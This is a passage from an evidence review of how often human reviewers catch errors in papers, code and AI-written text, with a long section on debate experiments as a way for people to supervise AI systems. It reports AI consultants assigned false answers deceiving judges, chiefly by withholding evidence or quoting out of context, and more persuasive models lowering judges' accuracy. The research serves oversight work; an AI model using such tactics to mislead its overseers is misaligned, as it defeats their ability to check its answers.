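These drafts were short and the doctors knew the subject, so neither length nor lack of expertise is a likely explanation. The task itself may be a better one, since the doctors were preparing replies to send and 14 of the 18 drafts had no such error. Biro and colleagues suggest that mostly reliable drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. In a survey afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance. The two-thirds figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 20 doctors and four errors in one simulated exercise.

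Nobody appears to have tested how often human reviewers find known errors in long AI-written reports, legal memos or proofs. Any estimate for such documents has to combine evidence from long texts written by people and short texts written by AI.

### How much several reviewers add

If one reviewer misses most of the errors, the obvious remedy is to use more reviewers. Suppose each reviewer has the same chance p of finding each error, and one reviewer's success tells us nothing about another's. The share of errors that at least one of k reviewers finds is then

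1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 40%, a single reviewer misses 60% of the errors. Three reviewers all miss an error with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, so together they find about 78%. If p is 30%, as was typical in the *BMJ* experiment, three reviewers would find about 66%.

The formula overestimates how many errors the reviewers find together when some errors are harder to find than others, because the reviewers then tend to miss the same ones. The table shows the effect of varying the difficulty while the average reviewer still finds 40% of the errors.

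| Chance that one reviewer finds an error | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Five reviewers | Ten reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% for every error | 40% | 78% | 92% | 99% |
| 70% for half the errors, 10% for the rest | 40% | 62% | 70% | 83% |
| 80% for half the errors, 0% for the rest | 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the middle row, the second and third reviewers mostly find what the first one already found. In the last row, extra reviewers soon stop helping.

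The journal experiments resemble the lower rows of the table more than the first. Biased randomisation was easy for *BMJ* reviewers to spot, but errors of context were hard. In the invented manuscript, 68% of reviewers missed the unsupported conclusions. Even if their misses were independent, three reviewers would all miss these conclusions about 31% of the time.

*Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues, 2015) provides much clearer evidence, although the errors it studied were not planted. Cole and colleagues asked 260 people, half of them medical students, to look for discrepancies, meaning statements that could not both be true, in the tables and figures of one published heart trial. They had already found 37 discrepancies through long analysis, and the readers found two more, bringing the known total to 39.

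On average, readers found 4.7% of the discrepancies, but some were much harder to find than others. No reader out of 260 noticed that the published figures implied a score of −24.8 for one patient on a heart failure scale that has no negative values. If every discrepancy had been equally easy to find, the chance that all 260 readers would miss a particular one would have been about 4 in a million. The easiest discrepancy, which 18% of readers noticed, was a difference between the two groups of patients at the start of the trial. Readers could see that difference by comparing two numbers, while the impossible score was only implied.

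The 4.7% is probably much lower than careful experts would achieve. Among readers who reported their time, the median was 20 minutes, and only 30% of all readers said they had looked for discrepancies in both of the paper's first two tables. Readers who had published research themselves and spent at least the median time found 11.5%. Cole and colleagues were also not neutral, because they had already criticised the trial and wanted journals to tell readers about such problems. But these weaknesses affect the average more than the pattern. Lazy or inexperienced readers would find fewer discrepancies overall, but that alone would not explain why 260 people all missed the same discrepancy.

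Readers also differed greatly. If they had all been equally able, about 15% would have found nothing, but 62% found nothing. The *BMJ* reviewers varied less, though still more than chance would explain. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critical article on peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, while equally able reviewers would have produced about 1.4. Differences between reviewers do not lower the average result of a randomly chosen panel, since each new member is as likely as the last to be good. But because reviewers differ, an editor who can identify the good ones may gain more from choosing well than from adding people.

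The simple formula may sometimes be nearly right. The four errors in the patient messages seem to have been about equally hard to spot, since at least 65% of the doctors missed each one and the average was about 67%. Three doctors checking the same drafts independently would then catch about 70% of the errors. The results from Saunders and colleagues can also fit the formula. Their AI critiques raised detection from 27% to 45%, about as much as adding an independent second reviewer with a 25% detection rate would have.

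### Human and AI reviewers of the same papers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, compared the points that human and AI reviewers made about 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human reviews were the journals' originals, and the AI reviews came from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which their developers have since superseded. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms. Nobody had planted errors in the papers, so the study has no detection rates.

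A second human reviewer raised only about 26% of the criticisms on the first reviewer's list. A second reviewer therefore mostly adds new points to a panel, but the low overlap also suggests that each reviewer finds only a small part of what there is to find. If two reviewers worked independently and all flaws were equally noticeable, the share of the first reviewer's points that the second repeated would equal the second's detection rate. In practice, the first reviewer's list will contain more of the noticeable flaws, so the second reviewer's true detection rate is probably below 26%. This rate is only loosely comparable to detection rates for planted errors, because many criticisms in a review are suggestions or requests that don't identify an error.

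On average, one AI reviewer raised 27% of the criticisms that a human had made. By the formula, three independent AI reviewers would together have raised 61%, but these three raised 46%. The models came from three different companies but missed many of the same things. They also repeated one another's criticisms much more than human reviewers did, though the AI reviews were shorter, which exaggerates that difference.

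A panel of both human and AI reviewers looks more promising. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms did not appear in any human review of the same paper, and the scientists judged 82% of these correct. Criticisms from the best human reviewer of each paper were correct 92% of the time, compared with 82% to 86% for the three AI models.

The human reviewers may have missed some problems because they never opened the material containing them. Of the 82 papers, 74% came with source code, and the median paper had 18 code files. Kim and colleagues, citing earlier research, say that human reviewers often lack time to inspect code or check a paper against other literature. They did not measure how often the reviewers of these papers looked at the code. But adding reviewers won't help find an error in a file if none of them opens it.

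The AI reviewers had access to all the files. In one paper about simulating molecules, an AI reviewer objected that the program passed a table of numbers to a standard equation solver without checking whether the solver could handle it. The reviewer tried the code on a difficult case, and the program stopped with an error. A person who read only the article could have suspected this weakness but not confirmed it. Even with this access, the AI reviewers lost track of material spread across long papers and their supplements, which was one of the main causes of their incorrect criticisms.

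## Judging a debate about a text the judge has not read

People who have no time to read a long text usually ask someone who has read it, but they can't easily tell if that adviser is mistaken or dishonest. One proposed remedy is a debate between two people or AI systems that have read the text, judged by someone who has not. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that the honest side would usually win.

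### What the judge sees and what the score means

Most of the experiments use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mainly old science fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question the experimenters keep the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and they favour questions that readers usually get wrong after a quick skim but right with unlimited time. One debater defends each answer. In the stricter versions the judge sees only the debaters' arguments and the short passages they quote from the story.

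Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one of the two answers. They assign the adviser the false answer half the time, without telling the judge when. A judge who always believes the adviser will therefore be right 50% of the time, as will a judge who never does.

These experiments measure how often judges choose the correct answer, so a judge can get full credit without identifying any error. The closest equivalent to a detection rate is how often judges reject a false answer that a consultant argues for, and the matching false alarm rate is how often they reject a true one. The comparison is rough because the consultant builds a whole case for an answer known to be false, whereas a planted error is usually one mistake in otherwise sound work.

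### Arguments alongside the story

The first two experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers in up to 500 characters, with one to three quotations from the story. The writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They could open the story, but had only 90 seconds. They had only the story for some questions, the story and the writers' quotations for others, and the story, quotations and arguments for the rest.

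The judges did best with the story and the quotations, and worst with the story alone. Adding the arguments gave no further help. Lack of time probably does not explain this, because most people answered before the 90 seconds ran out, and varying the limit from 60 to 120 seconds had made almost no difference in a pilot test.

The writers in that experiment never replied to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They also chose better judges, keeping the best 16 of 32 freelancers from a pilot test, and gave them five minutes per judgment. Judges could abstain. The first pay scheme made answering worthwhile only when they were at least 60% sure, and a later one raised that threshold to 75%.

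| Worth answering if | What the judge saw | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | Story and quotations | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| 60% sure | Story, quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| 75% sure | Story and quotations | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| 75% sure | Story, quotations, arguments and rebuttals | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

The arguments made no statistically significant difference to the judges' accuracy under either scheme. Leaving out abstentions, judges under the first scheme were right 81% of the time without the arguments and 78% with them. Under the stricter scheme, both figures were 83%. Poor writing does not seem to be the reason, since two people graded a sample of the arguments and gave them an average above 7 out of 10. With only 16 judges, though, the experiment could easily have missed a small benefit.

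### Debates about a hidden story

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, hid the story from the judge completely. Their 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve came from New York University's debate team and six from the research team. In each round a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and a consultant could write twice as much. The software highlighted genuine quotations so that the judge could trust their wording. Judges could ask questions, had no time limit, and decided when to stop, but each extra round slightly lowered their score.

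| Advisers | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% right (154 debates) | 74% right (96 consultancies) |
| GPT-4 | 78% right (87 debates) | 80% right (76 consultancies) |

With human advisers, debate was more accurate and quicker, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0. The debaters showed the judge only 3.5% of the story on average. The team estimated that even a perfect judge would score about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct.

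The 10-point gap between human debate and consultancy is barely statistically significant. Some of it may reflect who took part, because the team began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't add consultancy until June, and the group of debaters changed in between. Judges' accuracy also varied a lot, and the best two were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged.

GPT-4 was a weak debater. It quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did. In debates, 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. Judges also rated it much worse at answering its opponent's points.

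Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters. They used GPT-4-Turbo, a later model, and picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. They recruited 30 human judges and kept the 21 whose answers agreed with other judges' and who explained their decisions well. In the main test, each judge answered 47 questions over four weeks, which produced 953 judgments. Over the whole project, the judges spent more than a thousand hours on several thousand judgments, or very roughly 10 to 20 minutes per judgment.

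Every session had three rounds and a limit of 900 words, with 150 words per turn for a debater and 300 for a consultant. Judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. In a separate test, people who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, so they could sometimes tell which answer was wrong. In some sessions judges could comment between rounds, and in others they read a finished transcript, but this made no difference to their accuracy in debates.

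### Checking the quotations

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, software compared each quotation with the story and marked exact matches as verified. The team told judges to trust only the verified quotations. Without such a check, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the false answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

The team tested how much the quotations mattered, but only with AI judges. Accuracy was lowest when the debaters could only argue, higher when they could argue and quote, and highest when they could only quote. The arguments seem to have let the false side explain away evidence against it. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey partway through the project, 81% said they mostly used quotations to decide.

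A check like this confirms the wording of a quotation but not whether it is representative. A debater can still quote a real sentence out of context or leave out the one that settles the question. The check also needs a source text that everyone accepts, but much of an AI-written analysis may rest on the model's own reasoning or general knowledge, which can't be checked this way.

### Why the results differ

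| Experiment | Judges | Access to the story | Time for each judgment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 online workers | Whole story | 90 seconds | Quotations helped, arguments did not |
| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 selected freelancers | Whole story | Up to 5 minutes | No significant effect of arguments |
| Michael and colleagues | 19 debaters and researchers | Quotations only | No limit | Debate 84%, consultancy 74% |
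| Khan and colleagues | 21 selected annotators | Quotations only | Roughly 10 to 20 minutes | Debate 88%, consultancy 78% |

The findings look contradictory because the experiments made different comparisons. Parrish and colleagues gave every judge in the second experiment the story and both sides' quotations, then tested whether adding arguments helped. The judges in the two later studies knew only what the advisers told them about the story. Those studies compared debate with a single adviser who might be hiding half the evidence, which is a much easier baseline to beat.

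Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues gave human judges both sides' quotations without the arguments, so nobody knows how much of the benefit came from the arguments. The quotations may well account for most of it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, likewise attribute debate's advantage on stories the judge cannot read to the evidence it brings the judge from the text.

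Michael and colleagues suggest two further reasons why their debates worked and the earlier ones did not. Their debaters always knew there might be another round, so a false claim might draw a reply, whereas the earlier writers knew the exchange would end after one or two turns. Their judges could also ask questions. Khan and colleagues' results count against both explanations, because their debates had a fixed length and judges did equally well without asking questions.

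Results also differ for AI advisers. Michael and colleagues found no difference between debate and consultancy with GPT-4, while Khan and colleagues found a clear difference with GPT-4-Turbo. The discrepancy probably has more to do with how well each model could defend a false answer alone than with debate itself.

### When the consultant is wrong

In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants who argued for the false answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, so judges rejected 60% of the false answers. If about half the consultants were defending the true answer, judges must have accepted roughly 88% of the true answers to reach their overall accuracy of 74%.

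With GPT-4 as the consultant, judges rejected 87% of the false answers but accepted only 74% of the true ones. Consultancy scored well partly because GPT-4 lied badly, which let judges infer the correct answer when it defended the false one. When it defended the true answer, judges had no lie to catch and were left in doubt. A more capable consultant would remove the advantage judges gained from clumsy lies, and Khan and colleagues found that AI judges did become less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

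Consultants who argued for the false answer succeeded mainly by leaving out evidence. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the mistaken verdicts in human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. Khan and colleagues put the figure at 74%. When a judge asks for contrary evidence and gets none, there may be none, or the consultant may be hiding it. The planted errors in code and papers, by contrast, were on the page for a careful reader to find.

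Elasky and colleagues point out that assigning positions can make consultancy look worse than it is, because the consultant may have to defend an answer it would not have chosen. A real AI adviser would usually give the answer it rates most likely to be correct. If the adviser is right much more than half the time, a judge who trusts it will do well on average but will also accept its mistakes.

### An adviser who is usually right

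Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied an adviser of this sort. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a first answer, questioned GPT-3.5 freely, and then answered again, taking about seven minutes per question. Participants knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's direct answer was right for three of the four.

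The participants scored 71%, up from about 55% before the conversation. This was significantly below the 75% they would have scored by always accepting the model's direct answer.

Each participant faced one question that the model had got wrong, giving 192 chances to catch an error. Participants answered 72 of these questions correctly, or 38%. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, so the participant did not have to catch anything. In 40 cases, the participant drew out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from what the model said. Counting only these 40 cases, participants caught the model's error about 21% of the time.

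Before the conversation, half the participants read arguments the model had written for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a difference that chance could explain. They did significantly better on the questions the model had got wrong. However, they also moved less towards the model's answer in general, and the researchers found no clear sign that they had become better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Reading both arguments may only have made people more suspicious of the model, which signal detection theory would call a change of threshold.

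In a second study by the same team, people researched long AI-written answers online. They became more confident in the answers afterwards, even when the answers were wrong.

### Judges with opinions of their own

Judges often start with an opinion on real questions, though they rarely have one about the plot of an obscure science fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. They selected 68 judges, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o was both debater and consultant, with access to reference sources. Sessions had three rounds and took about 11 minutes.

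Across 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. Across 448 consultancies, it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Judges with mainstream views were much more accurate with debate than with consultancy (71% against 56%), but among sceptics the difference was small and not statistically significant (69% against 64%).

Judges' overall accuracy changed little in the paper's consultancies because consultants arguing for the false answer lowered it and those arguing for the true answer raised it. Judges were right in 140 of 230 sessions (61%) before hearing a consultant argue for the false answer, and in 86 (37%) afterwards. Half of those who had started with the right answer gave it up. When the consultant defended the true answer, accuracy rose from 62% to 84%.

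The table puts these figures beside the others. "Rejected" means that the judge ended up choosing the other answer.

| Adviser and subject | False answers rejected | True answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| People, hidden stories (Michael and colleagues) | 60% | About 12% |
| GPT-4, hidden stories (Michael and colleagues) | 87% | 26% |
| GPT-4o, COVID-19 claims (Rahman and colleagues) | 37% | 16% |
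| GPT-3.5, law, medicine and grammar (Recchia and colleagues) | 38% | About 18% |

The two "about" figures are calculated from overall accuracy. Half the people in the last row had also seen an argument for the other answer. People rejected false answers at such different rates that no single number describes how well they resist a misleading adviser. The rates were lowest where judges had their own opinions or knew that the adviser was usually right. In both cases, people accepted more than 60% of the false answers.

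### Very short debates on unfamiliar science

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used topics that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. In one example, the side defending the correct answer argued that a US ban in the 1970s had held back an existing market for supersonic passenger flights, while the other side argued that the government had only funded research and then lost interest. Participants chose an answer, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again.

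The study had 507 participants across five experiments, and the main comparison involves 172 of them. Among the 92 who answered a question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

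The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the final score of 57.6% does not clearly beat guessing, since the margin of error with 92 people is about 10 percentage points. The gap between the two groups' final scores is also small enough to be due to chance. The debate group started well below 50%, which left it more room to improve.

Human judges in the study were most accurate overall when their votes were combined. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three after the fact and weighted each person's vote by their stated confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. A simple majority vote reached 62.5%, close to the 62% that three independent judges would reach if each were right 58% of the time. Letting people discuss the debate in a chat room did not improve accuracy. Khan and colleagues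 had already raised accuracy from 88% to as much as 98% by combining the votes of six judges per question. Voting evidently helps much more when the individual judges are already accurate.

The debaters in Carro and colleagues' study wrote at most 100 words per turn and 600 words per debate. This kept participants' attention, but the result provides little evidence about long arguments. The researchers also wrote the true and false statements themselves and did not have outside experts check them.

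### Whether an opponent spares the judge the search

The main argument for debate is that it divides the labour. A lone reviewer has to search the whole text for a flaw. In a debate, the opponent has the knowledge and the motive to find it, and the judge only has to recognise it once the opponent points it out. This works only if the opponent finds the flaw and presents it clearly, and the judge sees that it matters.

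*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a mathematical analysis of people questioning an AI model. It sets one limit on how often a check passes a false claim and another on how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Some earlier theoretical work on debate treated the human's judgments as the definition of a correct answer, so the judge could not be mistaken.

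Human judges make mistakes, and so do honest debaters. Two of the research teams read the debates that judges had decided wrongly and noted the causes of each wrong decision. A single decision could have several causes.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Michael and colleagues (human debaters) | Khan and colleagues (AI debaters) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest debater used the evidence poorly | 46% | 67% |
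| Honest debater did not properly answer the other side | 21% | 26% |
| Judge missed a clear argument or key evidence | 38% | 25% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | Not possible |

The honest debater's poor use of evidence was the most common single cause of wrong verdicts in both studies, even though that debater had the whole story and often needed only one good quotation. Better debaters could reduce these failures, but the dishonest side would presumably improve too. The judge's failures are harder to fix with better debaters. In more than a third of the wrong verdicts in human debates, the honest side had made a clear argument and the judge had not taken it in. These percentages are a rough guide, because Michael and colleagues had two dozen or so wrongly judged debates to classify, and the researchers already knew which answer was right.

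A simple model gives a rough estimate of how often the debates settled the question. Suppose that each debate either settles the question correctly or leaves the judge guessing. In the human debates of Michael and colleagues, judges were right 84% of the time. If half of their guesses were right, about 68% of debates would have settled the question. In the debates of Khan and colleagues, judges were right 88% of the time, but people could guess the answers 60% of the time, so the figure would be about 70%. On this crude model, the opponent and the judge together failed in nearly a third of debates, though the judge still guessed the right answer in at least half of those.

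It is also unclear how much the opponent's criticism helps the judge, apart from the benefit of hearing both sides. Stanislaw and Todorov's formula for side-by-side comparisons can be used as a rough test. It predicts, from judges' verdicts on single consultants, how well they would do if they heard both cases together.

| Advisers | Predicted from consultancy | Actual accuracy in debate |
|---|---|---|
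| People, hidden stories | 84% | 84% |
| GPT-4o, COVID-19 claims | 68% | 70% |
| GPT-4, hidden stories | 89% | 78% |

In the first two rows, debate did about as well as predicted for two separate consultancies placed side by side, with no sign of an extra benefit from rebuttal. GPT-4's debates did worse than predicted. The predictions are rough, because they use small samples and assume the bell curves described earlier. The comparison may also understate how well the human debaters did, since each wrote less than half as much as a consultant and they still matched the prediction. But the results are consistent with the second experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which adding rebuttals to the arguments did not make judges more accurate.

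Hearing both sides is still valuable because an opponent can reveal evidence that a single adviser could hide. But this depends on the opponent being honest and able to find that evidence. Finding it is fairly easy in a 5,000-word story, because a debater can reread the whole story and one sentence often answers the question. In debates about long chains of reasoning, honest debaters have sometimes known that an argument was wrong without being able to say where.

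## Length and reading time

A debater can reread a 5,000-word story, but a reviewer with one afternoon for a 500-page report has to skim or skip most of it. When a text gets longer and the time to check it stays the same, people miss more errors because they read a smaller share of it or read it less carefully. If the time grows in proportion to the text, detection should fall only if reviewers get tired, forget earlier passages or lose track of how the parts fit together. Extra time lets reviewers read more of the text carefully, but it may not help someone who has forgotten page 10 by page 300.

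### A simple search model

A short formula gives a rough idea of what happens when time is fixed. It is only an illustration, and real reviewers depart from it in several ways. Suppose that a reviewer's attention moves around the text at random, and that every minute of reading a given line is equally likely to reveal an error there. The share of errors found is then

P = 1 − exp(−ct/L)

Here t is the time, L is the length of the text, and c is a constant for the reviewer, which is higher for people who read faster or notice more. The exponential term is the chance that the reviewer has not noticed a particular error when time runs out.

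If a reviewer finds 60% of the errors in 200 lines in an hour, c is about 183 lines per hour. The other rows of the table follow from this value of c.

| Lines | Time | Share of errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 hour | 60% |
| 400 | 1 hour | 37% |
| 1,000 | 1 hour | 17% |
| 1,000 | 2 hours | 31% |
| 1,000 | 5 hours | 60% |
| 10,000 | 1 hour | 2% |

A reviewer who read 1,000 lines in order, at 200 lines an hour, and stopped after an hour would do slightly worse, finding 60% of the errors in the first fifth of the text and none in the rest, or 12% overall.

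A reviewer can find more errors in a longer text even when the detection rate is lower. If there is one error in every 20 lines, a reviewer finds in an hour 6 of the 10 errors in 200 lines, or about 8 of the 50 in 1,000 lines. The reviewer misses 4 errors in the shorter text and about 42 in the longer one.

In this model, doubling the time has the same effect as adding a second independent reviewer, and raises detection from 60% to 84%. Like the formula for several reviewers, the model overestimates detection when some errors are harder to find than others. It would predict that OpenAI's contractors, who had about 50 minutes for perhaps 35 lines, found 99% of the planted bugs. That cannot be right, because the AI critics caught many more of them than the contractors did.

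The model also doesn't cover errors that a reader can see only by comparing distant passages, such as a total on page 3 that contradicts a table on page 90. A text with five times as many passages has about 25 times as many pairs of passages, so a reader who doesn't know which two to compare may need more than five times as long.

Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers started with the first file on the list in more than half of reviews. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes eye-tracking experiments in which people who spent longer on a first read through the whole program then found the defect faster. A longer program takes longer to read through, so a reviewer limited to an hour may have to skip that first read.

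### Small and large code changes

The most direct test is *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance* (Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, 2019), in which 50 developers, 46 of them professionals, reviewed three changes to a text editor. The small change had 31 lines and 3 defects. The two large ones had 233 lines with 10 defects and 490 lines with 9. The researchers planted most of the defects, and the rest were already in the code. Reviewers had no time limit.

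On average, reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in the large ones. The last column of the table lists the search model's predictions for the large changes, with c estimated from the result for the small one.

| Change | Average time | Lines per hour | Defects found | Search model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 lines | 8.5 minutes | 220 | 59% | Sets c |
| 233 lines | 26.9 minutes | 520 | 35% | 31% |
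| 490 lines | 23.9 minutes | 1,230 | 35% | 15% |

The large changes were about 8 and 16 times as long as the small one, but reviewers spent only about three times as long on them, so much of the drop could come from faster reading. The number of lines is a crude measure of how much there is to check. The model works well for the 233-line change but badly for the 490-line one, probably because the longer change consisted largely of moved code and had simpler logic.

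Some defects are easier to find than others, so Baum and colleagues also compared how often people found one type of defect, a call that passes two values in the wrong order, across the changes. In the small change, 38 of 50 people found it (76%). Of the 25 people who reviewed the 490-line change next, 9 found one of its two swapped calls (36%) and 8 found the other (32%).

A reviewer has to compare a swapped call with the method's definition elsewhere in the code to spot the error. The study's averages suggest that length reduced detection more for errors like this, which require knowledge of several parts of the code, than for other errors.

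| Change | Found, defects that need several parts of the code | Found, other defects |
|---|---|---|
| 31 lines | 76% (1 defect) | 50% (2 defects) |
| 233 lines | 21% (3 defects) | 41% (7 defects) |
| 490 lines | 35% (2 defects) | 35% (7 defects) |

The pattern rests on only six defects that required looking at several parts of the code to find, and just one of them was in the small change. But it is consistent with the results of a memory test in which 45 of the reviewers had to remember letters while doing arithmetic. Reviewers with better scores tended to find more of these defects (a rank correlation of 0.24), but scores were unrelated to how many of the other defects reviewers found (−0.01). Time spent correlated more strongly than memory scores with finding even the defects that involved several parts of the code (0.44).

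Reviewers showed little sign of reading less well when tired. They spent 30 minutes on the first large change and 21 on the second, and found an average of 3.7 defects in the first and 3.0 in the second. Time fell by 31% and the number of defects by 19%, so they found slightly more defects per minute the second time. They seem to have dealt with tiredness or boredom by stopping sooner. However, another 37 people gave up during the large reviews, and they may have been the most tired.

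Baum and colleagues always put the small change first and randomised only the order of the two large ones, so they did not randomise length. The changes also differed in their code and in most of their defects. The researchers could not tell whether people did worse on the large changes because the task overloaded them or because they chose to put in less effort than it needed.

Researchers also tested whether showing related pieces of code next to each other helps reviewers find defects. Eighteen people reviewed two large changes, one in a good order and the other in a bad order, with each file kept together. They found a median of 8.7 defects an hour with the good order and 5.5 with the bad one. Chance could explain the difference, and another comparison, which ignored file boundaries, gave no clear result.

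### First and last files

Reviewers of a long text may have less time or attention left for the end of it. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested this by keeping the length the same and moving the errors. Its 106 participants reviewed a code change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long, with one planted bug in the first file and another in the last. The order of the two bugs was random, and reviewers did not know that any had been planted.

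One bug was in a discount rule. According to the documentation, customers at levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code left out level 2. The other bug was a missing "break", a command that would have ended the UK shipping calculation. Without it, the program applied a second charge.

| Planted bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rule | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
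| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the discount rule is statistically significant. Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding this bug were 64% lower when it was in the last file. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) misreports these odds as bugs in the first file being 64% more likely to be found, and doesn't mention that the other bug showed no clear effect.

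People had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1. If screen time is a fair guide to reading time, the search model can estimate how much of the drop in detection comes from shorter reading. For the missing "break" in the last file, it predicts a detection rate of 41%, close to the actual 43%. For the discount rule it predicts 48%, so shorter reading would explain about half of the fall from 61% to 36%. The other half could be due to declining attention or, with groups this small, to chance.

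The two bugs called for different kinds of reading. One reviewer who found the missing "break" habitually looked for it in that type of code, while finding the discount bug required comparing the code with the documentation. A reader who is no longer following the meaning closely may still notice a familiar pattern, as with the SQL injection in the security experiment. Most participants did not notice the effect of position. After seeing both bugs, 73% said it had not affected whether they found the discount bug.

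Fregnan and colleagues also examined 219,476 proposed changes to 138 open-source projects. They found that files further down the list received fewer comments, even after accounting for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether a file contained tests. The correlation was weak (−0.20), and GitHub, which hosts these projects, lists files alphabetically rather than randomly, so early files could differ from later ones in other ways. The analysis also counted comments rather than errors found. These data show that the pattern is common in real projects, but the experiment is better evidence that position affects detection.

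### How fast people review

If detection depends on time per line, slower reviewers should find a larger share of the errors. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) examined two sets of records, covering 371 and 246 programs, from a training method in which developers review their own work and record the time and the defects. Review speed was related to the share of defects found, even after Kemerer and Paulk accounted for the developer's ability. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs.

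These errors occurred naturally, so the totals include only defects that somebody eventually found, and the true detection rates are probably lower. Kemerer and Paulk also had no control over how fast people worked. Developers may slow down when they find a defect, so finding defects could be a cause of slower review as well as a result of it. Still, their figure for code is close to the one from the experiment by Baum and colleagues, where reviewers found 59% of the defects in the small change at about 220 lines an hour.

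Companies have turned similar observations into rules. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews* recommends reviewing no more than 200 lines at once, or 400 at most, at less than 500 lines an hour. The size limit is based on the finding that reviewers reported fewer defects per line in larger changes. But nobody knew how many defects each change contained, so the larger changes may have had fewer per line to find, for instance because they included a lot of moved code.

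Field data also provide some evidence of fatigue. In a blog post about an industry study that recommends the same size limits, the programmer Conley describes reviewers who found defects at a steady rate for about an hour and then slowed down. Conley was suspicious of the steady rate, since it should depend on code quality and the reviewer's experience. If the slowdown is real, reviewers who spent five hours on 1,000 lines in one sitting would find less than the 60% in the first table. Several shorter sessions would reduce fatigue but require reviewers to remember more from one session to the next.

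### Skimming a long text

For prose, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) provides a large comparison of readers with and without enough time, although they were answering questions and not looking for errors. Most of the debate experiments used its questions, each of which has four possible answers. Two sets of readers got the same questions. Timed readers saw the question first, then had 40 seconds with a text of roughly 4,000 words and 5 more seconds to answer. Untimed readers read the whole text and answered all 20 of its questions, which took about 50 to 60 minutes.

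The timed readers were right 48% of the time and the untimed ones 91%. A guess is right 25% of the time, so if readers either knew an answer or guessed, the timed ones knew about 31% of the answers and the untimed ones about 88%.

Pang and colleagues also report that untimed readers scored 89% on the "hard" questions, but that figure is not comparable to the 48%. They defined a hard question as one that most timed readers got wrong, so a large gap was certain. The 89% is also the score for the majority vote of three people, whereas the 48% is the average individual score on all the questions. Even the gap between 48% and 91% is larger than it would be for ordinary questions, because the question writers earned a bonus for questions that the timed readers got wrong. The untimed readers' score is also slightly higher because their answers helped decide which answers counted as correct.

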